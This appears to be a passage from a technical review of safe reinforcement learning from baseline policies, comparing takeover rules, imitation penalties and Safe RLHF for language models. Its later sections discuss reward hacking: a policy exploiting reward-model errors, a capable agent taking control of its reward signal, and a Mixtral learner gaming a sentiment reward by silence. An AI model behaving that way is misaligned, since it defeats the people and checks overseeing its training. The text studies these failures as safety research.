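This argument is an inference from the formula. No experiment seems to have tested whether a clone's overconfidence blocks recovery under a cost limit. The nearest evidence is in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), where removing the KL penalty improved a pretrained navigation policy. The paper suggests that the policy could then adapt to obstacle arrangements that were rare in its training data, but this doesn't establish that the baseline was overconfident about them. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), a simulated drone that imitated an expert's circular path flew through an unsafe region, even after an added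 controller kept it closer to that path. Only a version designed to leave the path near the unsafe region avoided it.

A baseline can be well calibrated, meaning its certainty matches its accuracy, and still imitate unsafe behavior. The racing driver's recordings contain plenty of blind overtaking, so a Gaussian process trained on them would predict it confidently. A calibrated baseline also makes training riskier in unfamiliar states, because it leaves the learner free to try more varied actions where nobody has demonstrated what is safe.

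### Diffusion policies and newer remedies

Many recent robot policies use diffusion, which turns random noise into a sequence of actions in small steps. These policies can represent several ways of doing a task, which a single Gaussian can't, but they can still be confidently wrong. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained one on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, then placed pictures of a cat and a dog in front of the robot's cameras. The policy replayed one of its training sequences almost exactly. He and colleagues conclude that, with so little data, the policy works much like a lookup table. They propose using an actual lookup table, which raises a warning when the current image is too far from every training image.

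Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) also found in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that cloned policies put too much probability on the recorded actions where data are sparse. They train an ensemble on resampled versions of the demonstrations, then add noise to the recorded actions in proportion to how much the ensemble's predictions differ. A diffusion policy trained on these noisy actions produces more varied actions where the demonstrator's behaviour is uncertain.

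The experiments compared noise scaled to uncertainty with ordinary noise, which is added regardless of uncertainty and is similar to a variance floor. The learner practised with the clone, then chose the most promising of several actions that the clone proposed. After 1,000 practice runs of lifting a block, it succeeded 59% of the time with a plain clone, 62% with ordinary noise and 74% with scaled noise. Across three tasks and two amounts of practice, scaled noise did better than ordinary noise in five of six comparisons, although several differences were within the margin of error. These results support calibration for expressive policies, but the experiments had no KL penalty that the clone's certainty could inflate.

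Uncertainty estimates can fail too. In *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025) let a learner correct a baseline at first only where the baseline was uncertain, then gradually everywhere. Measuring uncertainty as distance from the demonstrations worked well when the demonstrations were good. It failed on two kitchen tasks whose recordings included aimless play, because the baseline could be wrong even close to the data. Measuring uncertainty as disagreement within an ensemble worked better on those tasks.

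*Rewind-IL* (2026) describes conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets an alarm threshold from calibration examples. With 99 examples and a permitted error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of their scores. The guarantee on the error rate assumes that new cases resemble the calibration examples, and a learner that moves away from the demonstrations breaks that assumption.

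Another option is to apply the imitation penalty only at demonstrated states, which avoids querying the baseline in unfamiliar ones. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. One version of the method weights the penalty by the estimated probability that the recorded action is better than the learner's own. If the recorded action's estimated value is 5, the learner's is 4, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the weight is 0.76. With standard deviations of 0.2, it is almost 1. On a block-stacking task, the approach reached a success rate of 92%, compared with 6.4% for an existing method. The penalty is a squared error, so it has no baseline variance that could collapse, but the weights depend on good value estimates.

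### The price of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process has to keep the demonstrations and compare each new state with all of them. Fitting one exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, and each later evaluation takes time proportional to the square. Rudner and colleagues measured the time for one round of training on the running task:

| Demonstrated steps | Neural-network baseline | Gaussian-process baseline |
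|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.0 s | 16.1 s |
| 5,000 | 11.6 s | 18.3 s |
| 15,000 | 12.0 s | 46.5 s |

Rudner and colleagues call the increase in training time modest, but at 15,000 steps training takes nearly four times as long. If the extra time grew with the square of the amount of data, 150,000 steps would take almost an hour per round. Storing all the pairwise similarities for a million steps would need about 4 terabytes, at four bytes each. Rudner and colleagues cite a method that handles more than a million points exactly, and they note that most sets of expert demonstrations have fewer than 100,000. Their result with a single demonstration also suggests that a designer could sometimes discard most of the data.

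Distance is harder to use with camera images, because two images can differ greatly in their pixels and still show nearly the same situation. Dodeja and colleagues therefore switched from distance to ensemble disagreement for their image-based task.

Watson and colleagues avoid the growing computation by approximating a Gaussian process with a neural network. Its wide last layer uses periodic functions, which make its predictions return to a broad distribution away from the data. Scherer and colleagues used such a network to improve a pretrained robot model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the network's cloned version. They also rewarded the learner for staying near the demonstrations or returning to them. On a simulated threading task, success rose from 14% to 92%. The calibrated network can't explain the gain by itself, because a comparison method that started from the same kind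 of clone, but had neither this reward nor the penalty, failed through most of training.

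## Using the baseline only in some situations

An overconfident clone does harm in the states where its actions are wrong. Lowering the pull weight β would reduce that harm but also weaken the pull in states where the clone is right. A designer can also choose the states in which the learner follows the baseline.

A penalty averaged over states can't rule out a particular unsafe act. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and one blind bend, where a careful guide overtakes 0.1% of the time. A learner copies the guide everywhere else but overtakes at the bend 50% of the time. It diverges from the guide by 2.8 nats at the bend but by only 0.003 nats per step on average, so a limit of 0.01 nats on the average would allow this behavior. If the guide takes control at the bend, the chance of a blind overtake falls from 50% to 0.1%. If the reckless baseline takes control, it rises to 70%.

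### When SOOPER hands over control

SaGui's guide takes over after the first unsafe step. SOOPER, the algorithm that Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026, hands over control earlier, while the baseline can still keep the episode within the cost limit. At each step t, it does the following:

1. It adds up the discounted cost of the episode so far, C_t.
2. It takes the learner's proposed action, a_t, and forecasts the cost of taking that action once and then following the baseline. The forecast, Q_C(s_t, a_t), is deliberately pessimistic.
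3. It lets the learner act if C_t + γ^t Q_C(s_t, a_t) < h_C. Otherwise the baseline acts.

Suppose the cost limit is 5, the discount factor is 0.99 and the episode has accumulated a cost of 2 by step 50. An action with a forecast future cost of 4 gives a total of 2 + 0.605 × 4 = 4.4, so the learner may take it. An action with a forecast of 6 gives 5.6, so the baseline acts instead. The rule applies again at every step, so the learner can regain control later in the episode.

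The forecast assumes that the baseline drives after the proposed action, so the learner can enter states that the baseline would avoid, as long as the baseline could probably get out of them within the limit.

The forecast comes from a learned model of the environment, made up of several neural networks that each predict what happens next. SOOPER adds a penalty to the cost wherever their predictions differ. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the baseline takes over less often.

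The learner trains on episodes simulated with this model. An episode ends wherever the baseline would have taken over, and the learner receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the baseline would have earned from there. If that estimate is 30 and the learner can find a safe route worth 50, it earns more by avoiding the switch. This lets SOOPER use ordinary reinforcement learning, with no cost multiplier to adjust. The learner also earns a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree, since data from those states improve the model.

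Without the early endings, the learner's costs stayed high on two tasks and it did not reach the best safe performance. Wendl and colleagues explain that the learner had no signal for when its actions would trigger the switch.

### What SOOPER's theorems guarantee

The safety theorem states that with high probability, the expected cost is within the limit in every training episode. A second theorem bounds the regret, the total return lost over N episodes of training, by

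O(Γ^{7/2} √N)

where Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the environment. If Γ were constant, 100 times as many episodes would raise the total loss tenfold and cut the average loss per episode to a tenth. In fact Γ grows with N, and the bound on the average loss shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. That holds for very smooth dynamics but may not for rougher ones.

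Both theorems require the model's uncertainty estimates to be reliable. The experiments use an ensemble of neural networks, which can have low estimated uncertainty even where its predictions are wrong, on inputs far from its training data. The theoretical surcharge contains a factor of γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99. In practice, Wendl and colleagues tune the surcharge. On the one task where they varied it, larger surcharges kept the learner within the limit more consistently, with little loss of reward.

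The takeover rule can be stricter than the limit it enforces. In the tractor example, the best safe policy overtakes blind one time in ten. But a single blind overtake has a cost of 1, ten times the limit of 0.1, so SOOPER would make the learner wait every time and earn 0.80 instead of 0.82. The regret theorem covers continuous actions with smoothly varying costs, so it doesn't apply to this example, but a similar loss seems possible wherever the best policy takes rare, high-cost risks.

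### Simulated robots and a real race car

Wendl and colleagues first trained cautious baselines in simulators with altered physics, such as a longer pole or weaker motors, then continued training under the true physics. SOOPER was the only algorithm that stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other algorithm that stayed within the limit. It also remained safe when random disturbances shifted each action by up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1.

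The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car chose an action 60 times a second, with delays in its controls and in the cameras that tracked it. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its simulator-trained baseline and stayed within the cost limit throughout. It also improved safely on a baseline trained on about ten minutes of real driving (25,000 recorded steps).

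Wendl and colleagues found that a baseline with low return did not hold the learner back on a navigation task. They used three baselines that differed in caution and initial return, and the learner reached the same high performance with all three.

The fast learning depended on starting from a copy of the baseline as well as on letting the baseline take over. In another test, the robot had to reach a goal half the size of the one its baseline had trained on. A learner that started as a copy of the baseline succeeded, but one that started from scratch did not converge within 200 episodes, even with the same baseline ready to take over. A third learner started as a copy but used a simple braking rule as its fallback. It was safe but learned more slowly than the first, whose fallback kept making progress.

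### When the fallback is the danger

SOOPER's guarantee depends on a safe baseline. Wendl and colleagues assume that the baseline meets the cost limit in every environment consistent with the initial knowledge. They also assume that, in every state, its expected future cost is no higher than the best safe policy's. For example, a driving policy that is careful but can't recover from a skid would fail the second condition.

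With a constraint-violating baseline, the rule does the opposite of what it should. Suppose an episode has ten bends, the limit is an average of one blind overtake per episode, and the reckless baseline overtakes blind at 70% of bends. At the first bend, the learner proposes to wait. Waiting adds no blind overtakes, but the forecast assumes that the baseline handles the other nine bends. Ignoring discounting and the surcharge, that gives 6.3 expected blind overtakes, which is over the limit, so the baseline takes control and probably overtakes blind.

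The forecast alone exceeds the limit at each of the first eight bends, and by the ninth the baseline has almost certainly reached the limit. Episodes therefore average about seven blind overtakes, however safe the learner's proposals are. With a baseline that overtakes blind 5% of the time, the forecast after waiting at the first bend is 0.45, so the learner keeps control.

Training in simulation also fails, because every simulated episode ends at the first step with the same final reward, whatever action the learner proposes. The learner therefore gets no signal about which action is better.

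The policy that takes over can differ from the policy the learner started from. In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a robot starts with a pretrained task policy and improves it through practice. When the predicted cost of the task policy's action exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy chooses the action. An unsafe baseline could serve as the initial task policy if the recovery policy is safe and the cost prediction is accurate.

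### Collecting data only from a safe policy

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) is stricter about safety and never lets the learner act during training. All the data come either from a baseline that stays within a set of safe states or from recordings that contain no unsafe states. The baseline can be mediocre, but it has to vary its actions enough to reveal better ones.

Q-learning normally values a state by its best-looking action, which is risky if the data contain no examples of that action. Lim and colleagues value the next state, s′, by the penalised formula instead:

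target = r + γβ ln Σ_a π_B(a | s′) exp( Q(s′, a)/β )

An action that the baseline rarely takes adds little to this sum unless its estimated value is very high. The trained policy is then proportional to π_B(a) exp(Q(a)/β).

The method makes training as safe as the baseline, but it doesn't guarantee a safe final policy. Lim and colleagues mix a small amount of random choice into π_B when they calculate the target and the final policy, so that no action has a probability of zero. With four actions and a 1% share of random choice, an action the baseline never takes gets a probability of 0.25%. If β is 1 and the network overestimates that action's value by 5 relative to the others, the trained policy takes it 27% of the time. The data wouldn't correct the mistake, because the baseline never tried the action.

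The experiments are small. On a frozen-lake puzzle with 16 squares, the learner learned faster than ordinary Q-learning and outperformed the baseline that collected its data. When balancing a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, the learner reached the best possible performance, while most competing methods failed or were unstable. When the force of the pushes could vary continuously and the baseline was cloned from recordings, the learner became too cautious and performed poorly. Lim and colleagues attribute this to errors in the cloned baseline.

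When the cost forecast permits, SOOPER lets the learner test actions the baseline avoids, so it can discover that some of them are safe. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* doesn't need a cost forecast, but it can't make such discoveries. It also has no separate cost signal, so it can't correct for an unsafe baseline.

### Judging a student by results

A takeover rule also determines whether a student can outperform its teacher. TS2C, the method of Xue and colleagues, avoids capping the student by comparing returns instead of actions. Leaving aside its check for uncertain estimates, the teacher takes over only if

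V_B(s) − E[ Q_B(s, a) ] > ε

where V_B(s) is the return the teacher would earn from state s. Q_B(s, a) is the return from taking the student's action a and then letting the teacher drive.

In the driving experiments, the margin ε is 1.2. Suppose following a slow car is worth 10. If overtaking is worth 9 with the teacher driving afterwards, the student may overtake, but if it is worth 8.5, the teacher takes over. An overtake that the driver must commit to for several steps can look worse than it is, because a cautious teacher would brake and pull back in before finishing it. The margin leaves some room for this.

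Xue and colleagues prove that the return during training is at least

J_R(π_B) − (1 − w)ε/(1 − γ)

where w is a weighted measure of how often the teacher intervenes. There is no matching upper bound, so the teacher's skill does not cap the student's. The lower bound is loose, though. With γ = 0.99 and few interventions, it allows the return to fall almost 120 below the teacher's, when reaching the destination earns a bonus of only 20.

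To test TS2C's takeover rule, Xue and colleagues replaced it with one based on agreement between the student's and teacher's actions, and the method performed poorly. Agreement rules can also cause too many takeovers when the teacher is overconfident. EGPO, which uses such a rule, did very badly with a teacher whose actions varied little, because almost every student action was improbable under the teacher's policy and triggered a takeover. EGPO did best on a pendulum task with one-dimensional actions, where the student needed to make only small corrections to the teacher's behaviour.

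TS2C also subtracts 1 from the student's reward just before each takeover, so the student learns to avoid takeovers. SOOPER's early endings have a similar purpose, but the size of the penalty depends on what the baseline could have earned.

### A distance limit for each state

A person can also take over, but people are more reliable at some parts of a task than at others. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) noticed this when people guided a robot arm to hang a decorative Chinese knot on a hook. The operators picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied widely at the hook, where the task requires precision.

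Their algorithm, SiLRI, sets a separate distance limit in each state. It fits a Gaussian policy to the person's actions, with mean μ_B(s) and standard deviation σ_B(s), and requires

‖μ(s) − μ_B(s)‖ ≤ κσ_B(s)

where μ(s) is the learner's action and κ is a constant. A neural network learns a pull weight β(s) for each state, which rises while the learner is outside the limit and falls once it is inside. The learner then maximises

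[ Q(s, μ(s)) − β(s) ‖μ(s) − μ_B(s)‖² ] / (1 + β(s))

With β(s) = 0, only reward counts. With β(s) = 9, imitation has nine times the weight of reward.

The rule used in training compares the squared distance with 6σ_B(s) + 0.1, which is looser than the formula for the limit suggests. For a very consistent person with σ_B = 0.02, the learner can differ from them by about 0.19 in each of the arm's six dimensions of movement, almost ten times the person's spread. To keep σ_B from collapsing, Zhao and colleagues update the person's model only once every 50 new samples.

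The SiLRI experiments covered eight real tasks with two kinds of robot arm, including folding a rag, opening a cabinet and inserting a USB plug. Training on each task began with 20 demonstrations, and a person could take over while the robot practiced. SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time needed by HIL-SERL, a leading method for learning with human help. On the cabinet task, SiLRI took about 15 minutes to reach that rate.

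After training, Zhao and colleagues tested four of the tasks again while moving the objects during each attempt. The table gives success rates without and with this disturbance, from 15 attempts each:

| Task | HG-Dagger (imitation only) | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 93% / 7% | 93% / 33% | 100% / 47% | 100% / 93% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 53% / 27% | 27% / 20% | 47% / 27% | 67% / 47% |
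| Hang the knot | 53% / 27% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 53% |
| Pick up a spoon | 87% / 27% | 47% / 27% | 87% / 60% | 87% / 80% |

With so few attempts, one success changes a rate by almost seven percentage points, but SiLRI's lead on the knot and the disturbed bin is far larger. ConRFT is a useful comparison because it also imitates the person, with a fixed weight of 0.5.

An ablation on the bin task tests the varying pull more directly. With a constant pull of 0.5, the robot learned just as quickly at first, but its performance fell as the person added more sub-optimal interventions. With no imitation, it took about 13 minutes longer than full SiLRI to reach similar performance.

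SiLRI also depended less on the operator's skill than HG-Dagger did. On the block-pushing task, a skilled operator needed 99 steps per success and an unskilled one 125. Averaged over one training run with each operator, SiLRI succeeded about 74% of the time near the end of training. HG-Dagger averaged 63% and varied much more.

The spread of a person's actions measures their consistency, not their quality. The former racing driver overtakes on blind bends very consistently, so SiLRI would tightly limit the learner's departure from the baseline exactly where it should depart. The experiments had no cost limit. The arms' movements had physical bounds and a person was ready to intervene, so the results cover clumsy baselines but not dangerous ones.

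### Correcting a reckless baseline with a second agent

*Safety Correction from Baseline* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) starts from a deliberately unsafe baseline agent that pursues reward and ignores safety. A safe agent then looks for the policy that meets the safety requirement while staying as close as possible to the baseline. Its multiplier on safety starts at zero, so it first copies the baseline's skills and then corrects the dangerous parts.

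The safe agent has no reward objective of its own, so it relies on the best safe behaviour being a small change to the reckless behaviour, as when a robot arm pushes a cube around an obstacle instead of through it. But in the tractor example, the safe policy closest to the baseline in KL divergence earns 0.46, while the best safe policy earns 0.82. Zhang and colleagues measure squared distance between actions instead of KL divergence, but they acknowledge that splitting the problem this way gives only a near-optimal policy.

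In one experiment, both agents learned from scratch to control a four-legged robot. It had to run fast along a corridor without leaving it or exceeding 1.5 metres per second. The competitors were four standard safe-learning algorithms, three of them with a cost multiplier:

| Algorithm | Return after 1 million steps | Final return | Final cost per episode | Steps to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
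| Dual-agent method | 898 | 898 | 1.8 | 0.5 million |
| CPO | 550 | 915 | 2.7 | 10 million |
| PPO with multiplier | 571 | 944 | 2.7 | 10 million |
| TRPO with multiplier | 546 | 918 | 2.2 | 10 million |
| SAC with multiplier | 330 | 450 | 2.1 | 6 million |

The dual-agent method needed 12 to 20 times fewer steps, but its return was 2% to 5% lower than the three best competitors eventually reached. The step count includes the baseline's training, which the comparisons for SPACE and SaGui left out.

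The method does not make training safe. The two agents have an equal chance of choosing the action at each step, and the trained baseline broke the safety rules on almost every step of an episode when it acted alone. Zhang and colleagues describe their aim as learning safety rather than learning safely. The approach therefore suits a simulator, or a task where violations during training do little harm.

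In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to push a cube around an obstacle to a target. The baseline was a fixed, pretrained policy that ignored the obstacle. The safe agent eventually succeeded in about 80% of attempts. CPO stayed below 30% after the same amount of practice, even though it began by imitating the same baseline. The baseline succeeded in about 50% of attempts when combined with a filter that corrected one unsafe action at a time. The filter was too short-sighted, which suggests that the learner sometimes has to leave the baseline's path well before it reaches the danger.

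### Moving a safe policy from recordings to practice

A policy trained offline to be safe, using recorded data, can become unsafe when it starts training online. Chen, Wei and Deng (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, identify two causes. The value estimates are wrong for online training, partly because costs are rare in the recorded data and partly because offline and online training have different objectives. The cost multiplier from offline training may also be unsuitable online.

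The second problem can be severe. With β = 0.1 in the tractor example, a multiplier of 0.61 keeps blind overtaking at the limit of 10%. If practice begins with the multiplier reset to zero, the best penalised policy overtakes blind 98% of the time. An initially safe policy would move toward that behaviour until the multiplier had risen enough.

Chen and colleagues' method, Marvel, first adjusts the value estimates to match the online objective. It then sets the multiplier with a PID controller, which responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The multiplier can therefore rise as soon as cost starts to climb, before a large excess builds up. Marvel outperformed the related methods that Chen and colleagues tested.

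The recordings may also be more useful than the policy trained on them. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that fine-tuning should preserve whichever performs better, the pretrained policy or the dataset. Their results matched this principle in 45 of 63 cases and clearly contradicted it in three. The experiments had no cost limit, so a designer applying the principle to an unsafe baseline would also have to compare costs.

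### Inferring costs from undesirable recordings

All the methods so far that correct for safety need a measure of cost at each step. OSIL, by Burnwal and colleagues, instead infers the costs from a small set of recordings marked as undesirable and a larger, unmarked set.

OSIL trains a network to give each step a cost between 0 and 1. It repeatedly compares a segment of a marked recording, N, with a segment of an unmarked one, U, and adds up the estimated costs of each. The predicted probability that the marked segment is worse is

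e^{C(N)} / ( e^{C(N)} + e^{C(U)} )

Training pushes this probability toward 1. For example, if the totals are 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88. Some unmarked segments are as dangerous as the marked ones, so individual comparisons can be wrong, but the marked segments are worse on average. A second training objective gives steps from the same short segment similar internal representations, and removing it made the policies less safe.

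The labels mark which recordings are bad, but not which steps made them bad. If every drive marked bad happened to be in the rain, the network could learn to treat rain as the danger. Burnwal and colleagues found that the estimated costs matched the true ones in most of their test environments, and that mislabeling some recordings did little harm.

The learned cost lets OSIL imitate the good parts of a reckless driver's recordings and avoid the bad ones. On navigation tasks and tasks with speed limits, plain cloning of the unlabelled recordings kept their high reward but also their high cost. OSIL's costs were close to those of a method given the true rewards and costs. Because OSIL penalises estimated cost on average, it doesn't guarantee safety in any particular state. It also needs many high-return recordings.

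### What each method has to know

| Method | What the designer must supply | What happens if the baseline is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | A safe fallback and reliable uncertainty estimates | The baseline overrides the learner's safe actions |
| *Safe-Support Q-Learning* | A varied baseline that stays in safe states | The data contain violations, with no cost signal to correct them |
| TS2C | Rewards and accurate estimates of the teacher's return | The bound on training cost rises with the teacher's cost |
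| SiLRI | A person who is consistent only where they are right | The learner stays close to consistent unsafe habits |
| Dual-agent method | A cost for every step and somewhere harmless to practise | The safe agent corrects it |
| OSIL | High-return recordings, a few of them marked undesirable | The learner avoids behaviour typical of the marked recordings |

A designer who has only a reckless baseline could combine two of these methods by correcting the baseline in a simulator, then using the corrected policy as SOOPER's fallback on the real machine. None of these papers tests that combination, and the correction would have to make the baseline safer than the real limit requires. In the ten-bend example, if the fallback overtakes blind exactly 10% of the time, its forecast is 0.9 after the learner waits at the first bend. With a limit of 1, adding a margin of more than 0.1 for uncertainty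 would take control away from the learner. A fallback corrected to 5% allows a margin of up to 0.55.

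## Pretrained language and robot models as the baseline

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. A language model first learns by imitation, predicting text that people wrote and then copying examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning then raises its reward, often with a penalty for departing from the first-stage model. This first-stage model, called the reference model, is a baseline policy. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the penalty is β KL(π ‖ π_B).

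In practice, the algorithm spreads the penalty over the tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer. The penalty for each token is about β ln(π/π_B), so a token that the learner picks half the time and the reference model picks 1% of the time gets a penalty of 3.9β.

The first of the penalty's two main purposes is to preserve what the model already does well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists fluency, following instructions and a general sense of which responses are reasonable.

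The second is to limit the damage from a flawed reward. In the driving examples, the reward was correct by definition. For language models, people can't score every answer, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that maximises this learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. A language model that moves far from its reference model also moves away from the kinds of answers for which its reward is reliable.

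### Correcting a harmful reference model

A reference model that gives too many harmful answers is a constraint-violating baseline. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful. Many of those prompts were designed to elicit harmful answers, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower.

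Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harm, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and safety labels. They then trained the language model to maximise reward under a limit on average cost, with a cost multiplier λ that rose and fell during training. They ran this process three times, and from the second round on, researchers wrote new prompts to expose remaining weaknesses.

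After the third round, the rate of harmful answers was 2.45%. In human evaluations, the final model's Elo score, a rating based on pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer its answer to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

The method reduced the rate of harmful answers from 53.08% to 2.45% even though it penalizes divergence from a harmful reference model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) confirms that the method includes this KL penalty. One reason for the improvement may be that the reference model, Alpaca, could already answer the same prompt safely or harmfully, which is partly why Dai and colleagues chose it. If Alpaca gave harmful answers at the same rate to every prompt, the reduction would require a divergence of only 0.64 nats per answer. For a prompt that draws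 a harmful answer 99% of the time, reaching 2.45% would require 4.4 nats.

Dai and colleagues also tried subtracting the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, testing seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other. Even the moderate weights did worse than the adjustable λ.

A policy can meet the limit on average cost and still give harmful answers, because harmless answers have negative costs that offset the harmful ones. Chittepu and colleagues describe two stricter successors. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

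### How the penalty interacts with λ

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, includes the KL term in both the reward and the cost, then divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. If the term has the same weight, β₀, in both places, the objective is

(r − λc)/(1 + λ) − β₀ KL(π ‖ π_B)

Multiplying by 1 + λ shows that the pull's weight relative to reward is β₀(1 + λ), so the pull tightens as the model becomes less safe, as in SaGui. However large λ becomes, an answer with one extra unit of cost keeps at least e^(−1/β₀) of its original odds relative to a harmless one. At β₀ = 1, this minimum is 37%, which could leave a harmful reference model harmful. At β₀ = 0.1, it is about one part in 22,000, so the tightening does little harm when β₀ is small.

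Huang and colleagues also started from Alpaca-7B. Their method measures the reference model's safety directly and requires the trained model's average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a chosen margin. They calculated λ values in advance from 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the trained models' safety improved by nearly the predicted amounts.

A larger λ made the models safer but less helpful. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the version of the method that uses reward and safety models was safer than the other methods, including Safe RLHF, at any given level of helpfulness.

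The accuracy of the predictions is less impressive than it sounds, because the same cost model was used to set λ and to score the results. Dai and colleagues had trained that model, which agreed with people only 74% of the time about which of two answers was more harmful. The GPT-4 comparisons are a more independent check. A margin guarantees improvement over the reference model but not safety, so a very harmful reference model needs a larger margin.

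Another successor, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), keeps the KL penalty and allows a separate threshold for each of several goals. In a further successor, Chittepu and colleagues freeze the model's weights and apply the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

A model could satisfy a limit on harm alone by refusing every request. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) therefore sets one limit on harmful help and another on refusals of harmless requests, each with its own multiplier. For a harmless request, the reward is 0.65 times the probability that the answer is useful plus 0.35 times the probability that it isn't a refusal. A flat refusal receives zero reward and also incurs the refusal penalty.

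### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

A cost limit covers only the harms that the cost model detects. For other harms, the KL penalty may be the main safeguard. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this safeguard is weak, because designers trust the people whose behaviour the reference model imitates, but the penalty measures distance from the model.

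1. Imitation makes the wrong divergence small. Training reduces KL(people ‖ imitator), but safety requires a small KL(learner ‖ people). Suppose a trusted driver never overtakes blind and the imitator does so 1% of the time. The first divergence is only 0.01 nats. A learner that copies the imitator exactly is zero nats from the imitator and infinitely far from the trusted driver.

2. In an unfamiliar situation, a well-calibrated imitator can't rule much out. If it has seen the driver only on dry roads, the hypothesis that the driver always accelerates on snow fits the data as well as many others. The imitator has to give that hypothesis some probability.

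3. A learner can exploit that probability cheaply. If the imitator gives the hypothesis a weight of w, acting as the hypothesis predicts costs at most ln(1/w) nats in total. With w = 1/1,000, a learner could accelerate on every snowy road for the rest of its life for 6.9 nats. Once it has accelerated a few times, the imitator also expects it to continue.

4. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward can have short descriptions, such as "find the actions that maximise this number". An imitator that favours simple explanations gives simple behaviours more weight, even when they are nothing like the demonstrator's.

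5. Nearly maximising a flawed reward is often harmful. If a capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal, for example, the penalty would have to prevent exactly that.

The main theorem combines steps two to four for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation and favours short ones. It shows that after an event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator. The bound on the policy's total divergence from the imitator depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the reward and the event, and doesn't depend on how long the policy runs.

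More training data helps very little. It makes simple events less likely to be new, but the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem does not show that a real KL penalty will fail. No one can run the idealised imitator, and describing a real reward may take many bits. A 1,000-bit description would make the bound hundreds of nats or more, so a much tighter budget might still prevent the behaviour. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is unrealistic but regard it as a formal version of very careful, open-minded prediction. On that view, better imitators would come closer to the failure the theorem describes.

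### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The learner played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. A separate program rated how positive each student reply sounded on a scale from 0 to 1, and the learner received that rating as its reward.

A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because it either became negligible once the learner found a high-reward strategy or kept the learner from improving at all. So Cohen and colleagues gave the learner a strict budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

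With a budget of 20 nats, the learner adopted a strategy of saying nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more of them. The learner used most of its budget on the first few silent turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the learner moved toward the same strategy with moderate success.

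GPT-3.5 judged the unmodified teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher in 89%. Lengthening the conversation without raising the total budget did not make silence rarer, even though the divergence per token fell. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token.

Completely adopting a strategy that occurs in one conversation in 22,000 takes 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student, so they infer that the learner is further from real people than from Mixtral. This is plausible but uncertain. Mixtral learned from web text, which includes broken transcripts, and a transcript with several empty turns may well continue with more. Mixtral could then be predicting web text accurately, and the problem would be that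 web text is a poor model of a trusted teacher.

The experiment is evidence that a small budget can allow a large and unwelcome change in behaviour. It doesn't test whether high-reward policies are simple because they are optimal, since silence is simple for other reasons, as Cohen and colleagues point out.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three hypotheses about a driver on snow assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6 to braking, and 0.01, 0.1 and 0.4 to accelerating. The imitator then brakes with probability 0.6 and accelerates with probability 0.01. The remaining 0.39 is the probability that it asks a person for help.

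If the set contains the true description of the demonstrator, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the demonstrator, and it cannot take an action that the demonstrator never takes. This holds with high probability rather than certainty, because the true description could fall outside the set.

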